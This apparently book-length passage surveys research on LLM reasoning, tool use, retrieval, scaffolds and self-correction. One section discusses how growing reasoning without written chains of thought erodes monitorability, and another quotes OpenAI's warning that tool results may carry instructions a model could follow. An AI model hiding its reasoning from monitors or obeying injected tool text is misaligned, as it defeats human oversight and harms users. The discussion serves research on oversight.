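Chain-of-thought prompting began with examples in the prompt, but for R1 these worked less well than an instruction to reason step by step. DeepSeek reported that examples consistently lowered the model's performance and recommended simply describing the problem.

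Researchers at Microsoft got a similar result with Medprompt, a much more elaborate scaffold they had built in 2023 to help GPT-4 answer multiple-choice medical questions. For each new question, Medprompt looked up similar training questions and put them in the prompt, along with chains of thought that GPT-4 had written for them. It then asked the new question several times with the options in different orders and took the most common answer. With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), Nori and colleagues reported that o1-preview scored 96.0% with a plain prompt. Adding examples to the prompt made o1-preview worse. Combining several answers could still improve it, but this multiplied the cost of an already expensive model.

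Absorption probably doesn't explain the whole six-point difference. OpenAI released o1-preview 18 months after GPT-4, and reasoning training is unlikely to be the only thing that changed. The examples helped GPT-4 but hurt o1-preview, which is better evidence of absorption because each model is compared with itself.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

R1-Zero's starting model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems. Perhaps it could have solved many of the others occasionally, and training only made it reliable. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued something close to this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p each time, it is

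$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. With one attempt at each, the trained model averages 47.5% and the base model 16%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will still solve only the easier one.

Yue and colleagues found that in maths, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had many. They concluded that the reinforcement learning of the time made models better at finding solutions the base model could already reach, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation from a stronger model widened that range.

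GRPO gives some reason to expect this, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The backtracking may not have been entirely new either, since Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that DeepSeek-V3-Base already reconsidered its own work before any reinforcement learning. They also showed that GRPO's formula penalises long wrong answers too lightly, which could partly explain why R1-Zero's chains of reasoning grew longer.

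One objection to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k rewards lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a correct answer only if another model judged the reasoning correct too. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model however many attempts they allowed. The objection is weaker for programming, where a guess will rarely pass the tests.

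Researchers at Nvidia thought the training runs had been too short. For *ProRL* (2025), they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks, including logic puzzles, that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. On some maths benchmarks, though, the researchers saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues.

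These results are compatible if training gradually extends the range of problems a model can solve. A model that becomes reliable on easier puzzles may occasionally begin to solve harder ones, and it can then learn from those successes. A short run on one kind of problem would mostly make the model more reliable at what it can already do, while a long, varied run could teach it to solve new problems. This explanation is plausible but not established, since all of these experiments used far less computation than companies now use for their strongest models.

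The dispute matters for claims about model limits, and even the sceptical position undermines many of them. If Yue and colleagues are right, base models could already solve many of the problems that they nearly always failed. Someone who asks a question only once may not care which side is right, because 95 correct answers in a hundred are useful straight away, while two in a hundred are of little use unless something can pick them out.

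### Reasoning without written steps

Models may next stop needing to write out their reasoning, at least for problems of moderate length. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how much models can do with no chain of thought, using a time horizon, the time a person typically needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Across 43 benchmarks, this horizon doubles roughly once a year, with doubling times between 246 and 387 days depending on the subject. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason in writing. At these rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 16 in two years with written reasoning and about 4 without it.

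Redwood Research concludes that most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. The ratio between the two estimates is rough, because they come from different kinds of tasks and Redwood's tasks include some factual recall. *ARC-AGI-3* supports this conclusion with another kind of test. As of March 2026, models that did not reason during the test still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which take a person about 30 seconds on average.

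Still, a horizon that doubles every year is growing fast. Pachocki writes that better pretraining is making OpenAI's models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, before it learns to follow instructions or work on tasks. Wang and colleagues studied the connection in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They compared reasoning ability with perplexity, a measure of how well the pretrained model predicts text:

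$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big)$$

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity tend to reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes to a model's architecture also improve this kind of reasoning.

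*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks all the leading companies to publish their own evidence. The correlation doesn't reveal the mechanism, since models with lower perplexity usually also have more parameters and more training data. But it does suggest that this ability will keep growing as a by-product of ordinary pretraining, even if no developer trains for it. That would make AI systems harder to oversee, because the people who oversee them rely heavily on reading written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such oversight possible are already weakening.

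Changes in architecture could speed this up. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the input through the same layers several times before producing a token. This gives the model extra depth without writing out intermediate steps, though there are still theoretical limits on what any fixed number of layers can compute in one pass.

Some models also benefit from tokens that carry no reasoning. In the 2022 experiment, a row of dots barely improved the performance of Google's models. In late 2025 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported that several recent models solved more maths problems when meaningless filler, such as a string of numbers, came between the problem and the answer. These models can apparently use the extra forward passes to do work that earlier models had to write down.

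## What models learn of tool use and retrieval, and what stays outside

A model can reason step by step using only its own text, but to use a tool it also needs a separate program, such as a calculator or a search engine, which stays outside the weights. Training can improve how the model decides whether to call the tool, what it writes in the call and how it reads the result.

### ReAct, a loop written as a prompt

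Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, connected PaLM to Wikipedia without further training. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles, they solved six questions by hand and put the solutions in the prompt. Each solution cycled through a thought, an action and the text the action returned. The three possible actions were "search", which returned the first five sentences of a named article; "lookup", which returned the next sentence containing a given phrase; and "finish", which gave the answer.

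A hand-written program recognised each action in PaLM's text, carried it out and called the model again with the result. The program also controlled when to stop an unfinished attempt, which was after seven steps on HotpotQA. In the version that did best on HotpotQA, the program then switched to a majority vote over 21 ordinary chains of thought.

ReAct alone answered 27.4% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, slightly fewer than chain of thought without any tool (29.4%). The version with the vote reached 35.1%. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures. Made-up facts caused 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none with ReAct. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought, often because the model repeated the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. So Wikipedia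 fixed the problem of missing facts, but PaLM wasn't good at searching it.

ReAct looked stronger on ALFWorld, where it needed only one or two examples in the prompt to beat methods trained on thousands of tasks by 34 points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later traced that success to examples that closely resembled the test tasks. Even replacing words with synonyms could hurt its performance.

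Yao and colleagues also trained the loop into smaller versions of PaLM. On these models, ReAct was the worst of the four methods they compared with prompting alone, but the best after fine-tuning on 3,000 transcripts that had ended in correct answers. With ReAct, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model.

### Toolformer, which keeps the calls that help

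The ReAct transcripts still came from questions with known answers. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, found a way to learn tool use from ordinary web text. They used GPT-J, the same model as in STaR, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translation system and a question-answering system. The method has four steps:

1. A prompt with a few examples gets GPT-J to insert possible tool calls into a text. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", it might insert a call to the calculator for 400 / 1400 just before "29%".
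2. Software runs every call and records the result, here 0.29.
3. Software checks whether the result makes the next few tokens easier to predict, and deletes the call if it doesn't.
4. GPT-J trains on the same texts with the remaining calls left in.

The third step replaces the answer key. Let L be the model's loss on the tokens after the call, which is lower when the model gives them a higher probability. The software keeps a call if

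$$\min\big(L(\text{no call}),\, L(\text{call without result})\big) - L(\text{call with result}) \ge \tau$$

where τ is a threshold that Schick and colleagues set separately for each tool. The minimum is there because the wording of a call can itself be a hint, and they wanted to keep only calls whose results added something. The loss covers five tokens, with weights that fall from 1/3 for the nearest to 1/15 for the last. Suppose the result raises the probability of "29" from 5% to 90% and changes nothing else. The loss then falls by ln(0.9/0.05)/3, or about 0.96, so the call would survive a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 1.0.

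Useful calls to the calculator were rare. At a threshold of 1.0, the method found 994 examples for the calculator and almost 61,000 for Wikipedia search.

After training, GPT-J wrote tool calls unprompted. Software paused the model at the end of each call, ran the tool, inserted the result and let the model continue. On a test of completing factual statements, the trained model, Toolformer, beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 5 to 19 points, depending on the set of statements. It also beat a GPT-3 about 25 times its size. For 98.1% of the statements, Toolformer called its question-answering tool, which was another language model with its own access to documents, so most of the knowledge came from outside GPT-J.

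Some of the rules for when to call a tool also remained in the software. The software started a call whenever the opening marker was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, because Schick and colleagues wanted the model to use its tools more. It also limited the model to one call per input, so that the model couldn't get stuck calling tools forever.

### Function calling and tools inside the chain of thought

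Toolformer learned five tools. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that could call functions they had not seen before. A developer describes the functions in the request, such as get_current_weather, which takes a location and a unit. OpenAI had fine-tuned the models to recognise when a request needs one of these functions and to reply with the function's arguments in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. The developer's code then runs the function and returns the result to the model.

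The programmer Simon Willison, in a note with the same title as the announcement, called this "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". Developers no longer needed worked examples to teach the model a format, or a heuristic parser to interpret its output, but they still had to decide which functions to offer. OpenAI warned that text returned by a tool could contain instructions that the model might follow, and advised developers to ask users for confirmation before sending an email or making a purchase.

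Fine-tuning of this kind teaches single calls well, but many tasks need a series of calls, each depending on the last result. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, to use tools as part of their reasoning. According to their system card, these models call tools in the middle of a chain of thought, for example to crop an image they are examining. When a user asks how California's energy use this summer will compare with last year's, the model can search for utility data, write a forecast in Python and draw a graph, without a script that fixes the order of these steps. With Python, o4-mini solved 99.5% of the problems on the 2025 AIME and o3 solved 98.4%. OpenAI cautions against comparing these scores with those of models without tools, because having a computer makes the exam easier.

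Developers have since trained models inside complete scaffolds. McAteer dates this change to codex-1, a coding model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks and announced in May 2025.

Models are less reliable at learning to recognise when a tool is unnecessary. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tracked models trained on competition maths with a tool and a reward based on the outcome. During training, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8, more than the study's upper estimate of how many calls a correct solution could reasonably need. Training gives a model no incentive to make fewer calls if the reward doesn't penalise them.

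### Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers

A model without tools can work out 483,920,175,638 × 705,316,842,927 in writing by splitting each number into four three-digit blocks and multiplying every block of the first by every block of the second. This gives 16 small products, from 638 × 927 = 591,426 to 483 × 705 = 340,515.

The model then adds the products that belong in the same position and carries the excess to the left. For example, the products in the third position from the right are 201,608, 147,350 and 852,840. They add up to 1,201,798, and a carry of 700 makes 1,202,498, so the model writes 498 and carries 1,202. The final answer is 341,317,050,509,673,498,012,426.

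This multiplication takes 31 steps, counting every product, addition and carry. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never catches a mistake, will get the answer right about 73% of the time. At 99.9% per step, this rises to 97%. Small improvements in basic arithmetic can therefore look like a new ability to multiply long numbers.

With a tool, the model writes one line of Python that multiplies the two numbers, and the interpreter returns the exact product. The model only has to recognize that it should make the call, then copy 24 digits into it and 24 digits out. If it miscopies a digit into the call, Python will multiply the wrong numbers.

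Training can improve either method, but only the written one works without an interpreter. The written method is much slower, though, so a developer who can provide Python has little reason to want the model to do without it.

### Retrieval by a fixed pipeline

Retrieval supplies facts that a model doesn't have in its weights. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the usual method its name, often shortened to RAG. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. A neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that makes it possible to compare texts by content. These vectors formed the index. The system then handled every question in the same way:

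1. A second network turned the question into a vector.
2. Software found the 5 or 10 passages whose vectors matched it best.
3. Software joined each passage to the question and gave the combined text to BART, a language model with 400 million parameters.
4. The system combined BART's predictions, giving more weight to passages that matched the question better.

In symbols, for a question x, an answer y and passages z,

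$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z), \qquad p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(d(z)^{\top} q(x)\big)$$

Here q(x) is the question's vector and d(z) is the passage's. The product of the two is large when they match well.

Lewis and colleagues trained BART and the question network together on pairs of questions and answers, so even this pipeline learned something about what to look for and how to read it. Training the question network raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 41.2% to 44.0%. But the lookup was hard-coded to happen exactly once, before the model wrote anything. Many later pipelines skip the joint training and paste the retrieved passages into the prompt of an existing model.

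One of their experiments shows why the index is hard to absorb. They listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and built an index from Wikipedia at each date. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 office-holders with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 office-holders with the 2018 index. When the index and the date didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% or less. The weights were the same throughout, so replacing the index was enough to update most of the system's answers about these offices.

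### Models that choose their own searches

OpenAI trained a model to search before ReAct did it with a prompt. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text-only web browser for GPT-3. The model was given the question, part of the current page and a summary of its earlier steps, and it replied with a command, such as to search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. One command ended the browsing, and the model then wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

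GPT-3 couldn't use these commands, so Nakano and colleagues first trained it to imitate people who used the browser to answer about 6,000 questions. They also collected about 21,500 judgments of which of two answers was better, and used them to train a second model to score answers. Evaluators preferred the best WebGPT version's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. That version still relied on a scaffold to sample 64 answers and pick the one with the highest score.

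Demonstrations are expensive, and they teach the model to search the way people do. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used reinforcement learning instead, much as DeepSeek had for R1-Zero. Their prompt allowed the model to search as often as it liked but gave no advice on how. Each attempt went as follows:

1. The model reasoned in writing until it produced a search query or a final answer.
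2. After a query, software fetched three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, pasted them into the text and let the model continue.
3. If the model stopped without producing either, software inserted a short remark that the action was incorrect and let it try again.
4. The attempt ended with an answer or at a fixed limit on the number of actions.

The reward was 1 if the answer exactly matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues left the retrieved passages out of the training update, because the model hadn't written them. Including them lowered average accuracy from 43.1% to 34.3%.

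They tested the method on seven sets of questions, using the same retriever and Wikipedia copy for every approach that searched.

| Approach | Average accuracy, 7 billion parameters | Average accuracy, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 18.1% | 13.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, no search (better of two versions) | 27.6% | 22.9% |
| Prompted to run its own searches (Search-o1) | 20.6% | 25.5% |
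| Fixed pipeline with one lookup | 30.4% | 27.0% |
| Search-R1 (better of two versions) | 43.1% | 32.5% |

Untrained models did worse when they ran their own searches than when a fixed pipeline searched for them, but after training they did better. This is good evidence that a scaffold's decision policy can help one model and hinder another.

The gap of 12.7 points for the larger model probably overstates the benefit of letting a model choose its own searches, because Search-R1 had trained on two of the seven question sets and the fixed pipeline had no such training. Even without search, reinforcement learning raised the larger model's accuracy from 18.1% to 27.6%, and some of that improvement may have come from learning to phrase answers the way the answer key does. A fairer comparison would have used a fixed pipeline whose model had been trained to answer from the retrieved passages. Still,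 accuracy also rose on the five sets that Search-R1 hadn't trained on. On Bamboogle, whose questions need several facts, it rose from 20.8% to 43.2%.

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a product that searches the live web. OpenAI trained a version of o3 with reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks, and says the model learned to plan a search, backtrack and change course based on what it found. Some tasks had a known answer. For open-ended tasks, another model graded the result against a list of criteria, according to the system card. Deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 9.1% for o1, although only deep research could browse and run Python. OpenAI acknowledged that deep research could have trouble telling authoritative sources from rumours.

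The division between model and software differed from system to system:

| System | What training put into the model | What stayed outside |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, prompted | Nothing, since the prompt supplied the policy | Wikipedia, the parser, the step limit |
| Toolformer | Where to call a tool, which one, and with what input | The five tools, the limit of one call |
| Function calling | Whether to call a described function, and its arguments | The code that runs it, the user's confirmation |
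| Pipeline of Lewis and colleagues | How to encode a question and read passages | The index, the single lookup |
| WebGPT | Queries, links to follow, passages to quote, when to stop | Bing, the summary of earlier steps, the choice among 64 answers |
| Search-R1 | When to search, what for, how to use the results | The retriever, the 2018 Wikipedia, the action limit |
| Deep research | Planning, browsing, backtracking, use of Python | The live web, the sandbox, access to private sources |

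### Whether retrieval pipelines are obsolete

Large collections still need retrieval pipelines, though some engineers consider them obsolete now that models can search for themselves and read very long inputs. Long context windows do make them unnecessary for small collections. GPT-6 Astra's window holds about a million tokens, enough for a company handbook or the 400 invoices. The Wikipedia collection of Lewis and colleagues has about 2.1 billion words, which would fill that window at least 2,000 times. Even when a large collection fits, reading it in full is wasteful because the scaffold has to resend the text at every turn.

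The case for letting the model search is stronger. A pipeline with a single lookup can't use what it finds to decide what to look for next, and this is a serious handicap when a question depends on several facts. A model trained to search is likely to do better on such questions. Search-R1 also shows that models search poorly without this training, although it tested small models from early 2025 and current ones search far better.

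Search-R1 still needed an index. Its retriever matched vectors of queries and passages, much like the one from 2020. The model replaced the rule that the system searches once, at the start, using the user's own words. That rule still makes sense for simple questions with one obvious source, where it is quick and cheap. OpenAI's deep research took 5 to 30 minutes per question at its release. In February 2026 OpenAI let users connect it to their own apps and restrict its searches to sites they trust. Someone still has to maintain those sources and decide who may read them, however well the model searches.

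In some settings, general tools can replace specialised ones. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) compared AgeMem, a system with six special memory tools, with a model that saved notes as ordinary files and found them again with shell commands. Late in training, the model using files stored a note, retrieved it and used it in 20.9% of its attempts. AgeMem, trained in the same way, never did. The study attributes this failure to the model's trouble writing calls in an unfamiliar format, rather than to the abilities of the special tools.

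### Dependence on the tools used in training

The same study tested this explanation by changing a single tool, so that the model edited files through a patch tool like the one in Codex instead of through the shell. Although the patch tool was powerful and the model practised with it throughout training, average success was 48.6%, compared with 54.4% for the shell. Software still couldn't read 11.7% of the model's responses after training. The model evidently still tended to use formats from its earlier training.

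Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained a model to do household tasks in ALFWorld with 13 tools they had defined, such as Go and Take. They then gave it the same tasks with the tools' functions renamed and grouped into five larger tools, which the prompt described. For instance, going to a drawer changed from a call to Go into a call to ReceptacleControl with "navigate_to" as the action.

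Kim and colleagues varied how much help the scaffold gave during training. The minimal scaffold gave a one-line description of each tool. Models trained with it did about as well with the original tools as models that had more help, but their success rate dropped drastically with the regrouped tools. Models trained with a more informative scaffold, which listed the valid tools at each step, did much better with the regrouped tools. But that list came from the game's simulator, and few real environments can supply one.

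*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes one way unfamiliar tools cause failures in programming tasks. When Nvidia's Nemotron-3 30B had only a command line, it kept writing calls to tools it knew from training, which the scaffold couldn't run. Its average attempt ended after 15 turns, compared with 71 when it had predefined tools. The larger 120B model could combine shell commands well enough that the predefined tools seemed to add mostly overhead.

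A change of scaffold doesn't always hurt. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, trained a personal assistant that did better when they moved it to a stronger scaffold called ZeroClaw, completing 73.9% of its tasks within three attempts instead of 59.6%. And some of what a model learns in one scaffold carries over to others. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a model in ZeroClaw and tested it in two scaffolds it had never used:

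| Test scaffold | Before training | Trained in ZeroClaw only | Gain from training in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroClaw | 32.5% | 46.0% | 16.0 points |
| OpenClaw | 11.4% | 14.7% | 9.5 points |
| Codex | 12.2% | 16.8% | 20.3 points |

So about a quarter to a third of the gain in points carried over, and training in all three scaffolds helped everywhere, including in ZeroClaw itself. *Harness-S* (2026) also found that a model kept its lead over others in Claude Code and OpenClaw, though it scored lower there than in its training scaffold. But varied training may help only with the variations it includes. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), training on seven versions of a tool interface raised scores by 3.0 points on those versions and by 0.3 points on others.

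Developers can avoid the problem by shipping the model with the tools it used in training, as *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) recommends. On one coding benchmark, a set of improved tools added 4.8 points for a model that had trained with them and 2.0 points for one that hadn't.

A model's dependence on a particular scaffold makes its low scores harder to interpret. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites results from Polar, a system that trains models inside existing scaffolds by intercepting their calls to the model. One model gained 0.6 points from training in Qwen Code, its developer's scaffold, and 22.6 points from training in Codex. The most likely explanation is that the model could already work well in Qwen Code, and that its low score in Codex before training came largely from unfamiliar tools. Someone who had tested it only in Codex could easily have mistaken this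 unfamiliarity for a lack of programming ability.

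## Self-critique, checking and choosing among answers

The hand-written invoice loop retried only when a script crashed, so it could not catch a wrong total. By 2023 researchers were building scaffolds that used the model to look for such mistakes. Some had the model criticise its answer and write a better one, while others generated many answers and picked one. Both kinds of scaffold need a way to distinguish good answers from bad ones, and most of the dispute about self-correction is about what provides it.

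### Loops that revise and loops that select

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single model with three prompts:

1. The first prompt gets an answer from the model.
2. The second gets feedback on that answer, with examples that show the model how to be specific.
3. The third gets a new answer, with all the earlier answers and feedback included.
4. The scaffold repeats steps 2 and 3 up to four times, or until the feedback meets a stopping condition.

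In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one by one, criticised it as slow, and replaced the loop with the formula n(n+1)/2. The method worked well where quality was partly a matter of taste. In conversation, judges preferred GPT-4's refined replies to its first ones about three times out of four. But on grade-school maths, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Poor feedback limited the gain, as ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

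*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a scaffold that lets a model attempt a task several times. After each failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the scaffold includes up to three of these notes in the next prompt. An evaluator decides whether an attempt has failed. In ALFWorld, a household text game, the evaluator was a simple rule that counted an attempt as failed if the model kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, the system completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds. On HotpotQA, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, and the model retried only the questions it had got wrong.

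Selection scaffolds try to pick a correct answer from many without changing any of them. Majority voting works for short answers but is harder to apply to programs, because two correct programs are rarely identical. DeepMind's AlphaCode systems generated up to a million programs per contest problem, then used filters and clustering to choose ten to submit.

### Revision without an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the best results had relied on access to the correct answers. In Reflexion's HotpotQA test, for example, the loop stopped as soon as the model answered correctly, so revision could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of loop with and without access to the correct answers, for up to two rounds of revision.

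| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Being told that an answer is wrong helps a lot on a multiple-choice test, because it eliminates an option. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model that guessed at random among the remaining options each time it was told it was wrong would go from 75.8% to 87.9% in two rounds. GPT-3.5's 89.7% is only 1.8 points higher, so feedback from the answer key could account for nearly all of the improvement.

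Without the answer key, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. They also suspected that asking a model to review an answer encourages it to change that answer, especially when the other options look plausible. They tried three wordings of the request, and none raised accuracy above that of the first answers.

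Huang and colleagues had two further objections to earlier work. In one of Self-Refine's tests, the feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt. The task was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words. When they put the full explanation in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. They also compared methods using the same number of responses. On GSM8K problems, debate among several copies of a model reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%.

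### Constitutional AI, or training on the revised answer

A year before that paper, Anthropic had already used self-critique to produce training data. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted a model that declined harmful requests and explained why, without needing people to label harmful answers. They started from a model trained only to be helpful:

1. They gave it a request designed to bring out harmful behaviour, such as one for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommended an app.
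2. They instructed it to identify what was harmful in its reply, using a principle drawn at random from a short list. It wrote that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. They instructed it to rewrite the reply accordingly, and it now advised against the idea.
4. After several rounds with different principles, they fine-tuned a model on the original requests paired with the final replies.

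The training examples left out the critiques, so the new model learned to start with the kind of reply that the old one had reached after criticism. In that respect the method resembles context distillation. It moves the result of self-critique into the weights without teaching the model to criticise itself.

A second stage used reinforcement learning. A model chose which of two replies better followed the principles, and Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on those choices to provide the reward. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmfulness.

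Self-critique probably worked better here than in maths because the models were already good at judging harm. On an older set of comparisons, they picked the more helpful, honest or harmless of two replies well over 90% of the time.

### SCoRe, or training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model to correct its own answers. Their starting model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, had the weakness that Huang and colleagues described. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% after a request to correct any errors.

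They first tried fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections, as in STaR. The best version gained only 1.8 points from revising, for two reasons. The training examples contained the old model's mistakes, so the new model got better at correcting those but worse at correcting its own. The models also learned to leave their answers almost unchanged, which is a safe strategy when most first answers in training are good. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts also produced models that barely changed their answers.

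Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and uses a KL penalty to keep the first attempt close to the original model's, so the model can earn more only by revising. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. With α = 2, the second attempt gets a reward of 3 for fixing a wrong answer, 1 for repeating a correct one, and −2 for making a correct one wrong.

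| MATH | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The effect of revising went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4, nearly all because the model spoiled fewer correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, a SCoRe version of Gemini 1.0 Pro gained 12.2 points from revising, compared with 3.0 for the original model. The SCoRe version also fixed nearly twice as many wrong programs as the original.

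Training on first attempts alone gave 61.8% on MATH. Training the model to revise gave 2.6 points more, but required a second response. Revision also helped when the number of responses was equal. With 32 responses per problem, a majority vote over independent answers added 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 answers, each revised once, added 10.5.

SCoRe still depends on a small scaffold, because it needs a second prompt to trigger the revision. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision.

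### Checking within the chain of thought

Reasoning models check their work without a second prompt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) examined solutions in which a model went wrong and then recovered. In five models without reasoning training, only 14 of 114 such recoveries began before an obvious error, such as a contradiction, had appeared. Models with reasoning training regularly went back to test steps that still looked correct. Models without reasoning training have some of the underlying ability, since *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that they can recover from mistakes that researchers insert into their reasoning.

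Much of this checking leaves the answer unchanged. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what eight reasoning models did after first reaching an answer to a maths problem. The models kept the same answer in over 90% of their later checks. These checks used between 17% and 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These figures exclude mistakes that a model catches before its first answer, so they understate the value of checking as a whole.

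Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on chains of thought with different amounts of checking. The versions trained on the most checking scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the least. As with Constitutional AI, training on the product of self-criticism mainly improved the first answer, which accounted for almost all of the gain.

Proofs are a harder case, because there is no final number to compare with a key. DeepSeek found that its proof-writing model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. Anthropic has met similar leniency in long coding tasks and uses a separate evaluator agent there. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained the leniency out. The model wrote a proof and then graded it, and the reward was roughly

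$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self-grading}}$$

The verifier supplied the first score. The second was high when the model's grade for its own proof matched the verifier's and the flaws it listed were real. A model could earn 0.24 for a worthless proof if it graded the proof as worthless, but nothing if it graded the proof as perfect.

After this training, the model's proofs improved as it revised them over up to eight attempts. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues still built a large search around the model. The scaffold started with 64 proofs of each problem, had the model check each proof 64 times, and had it use the criticisms to write new proofs for up to 16 rounds. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was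 90. The same model wrote and checked every proof, so training had moved the judgment into the weights, while the scaffold still ran the search. Unlike a formal proof checker, the model can still misjudge a proof.

### The 2023 finding in later tests

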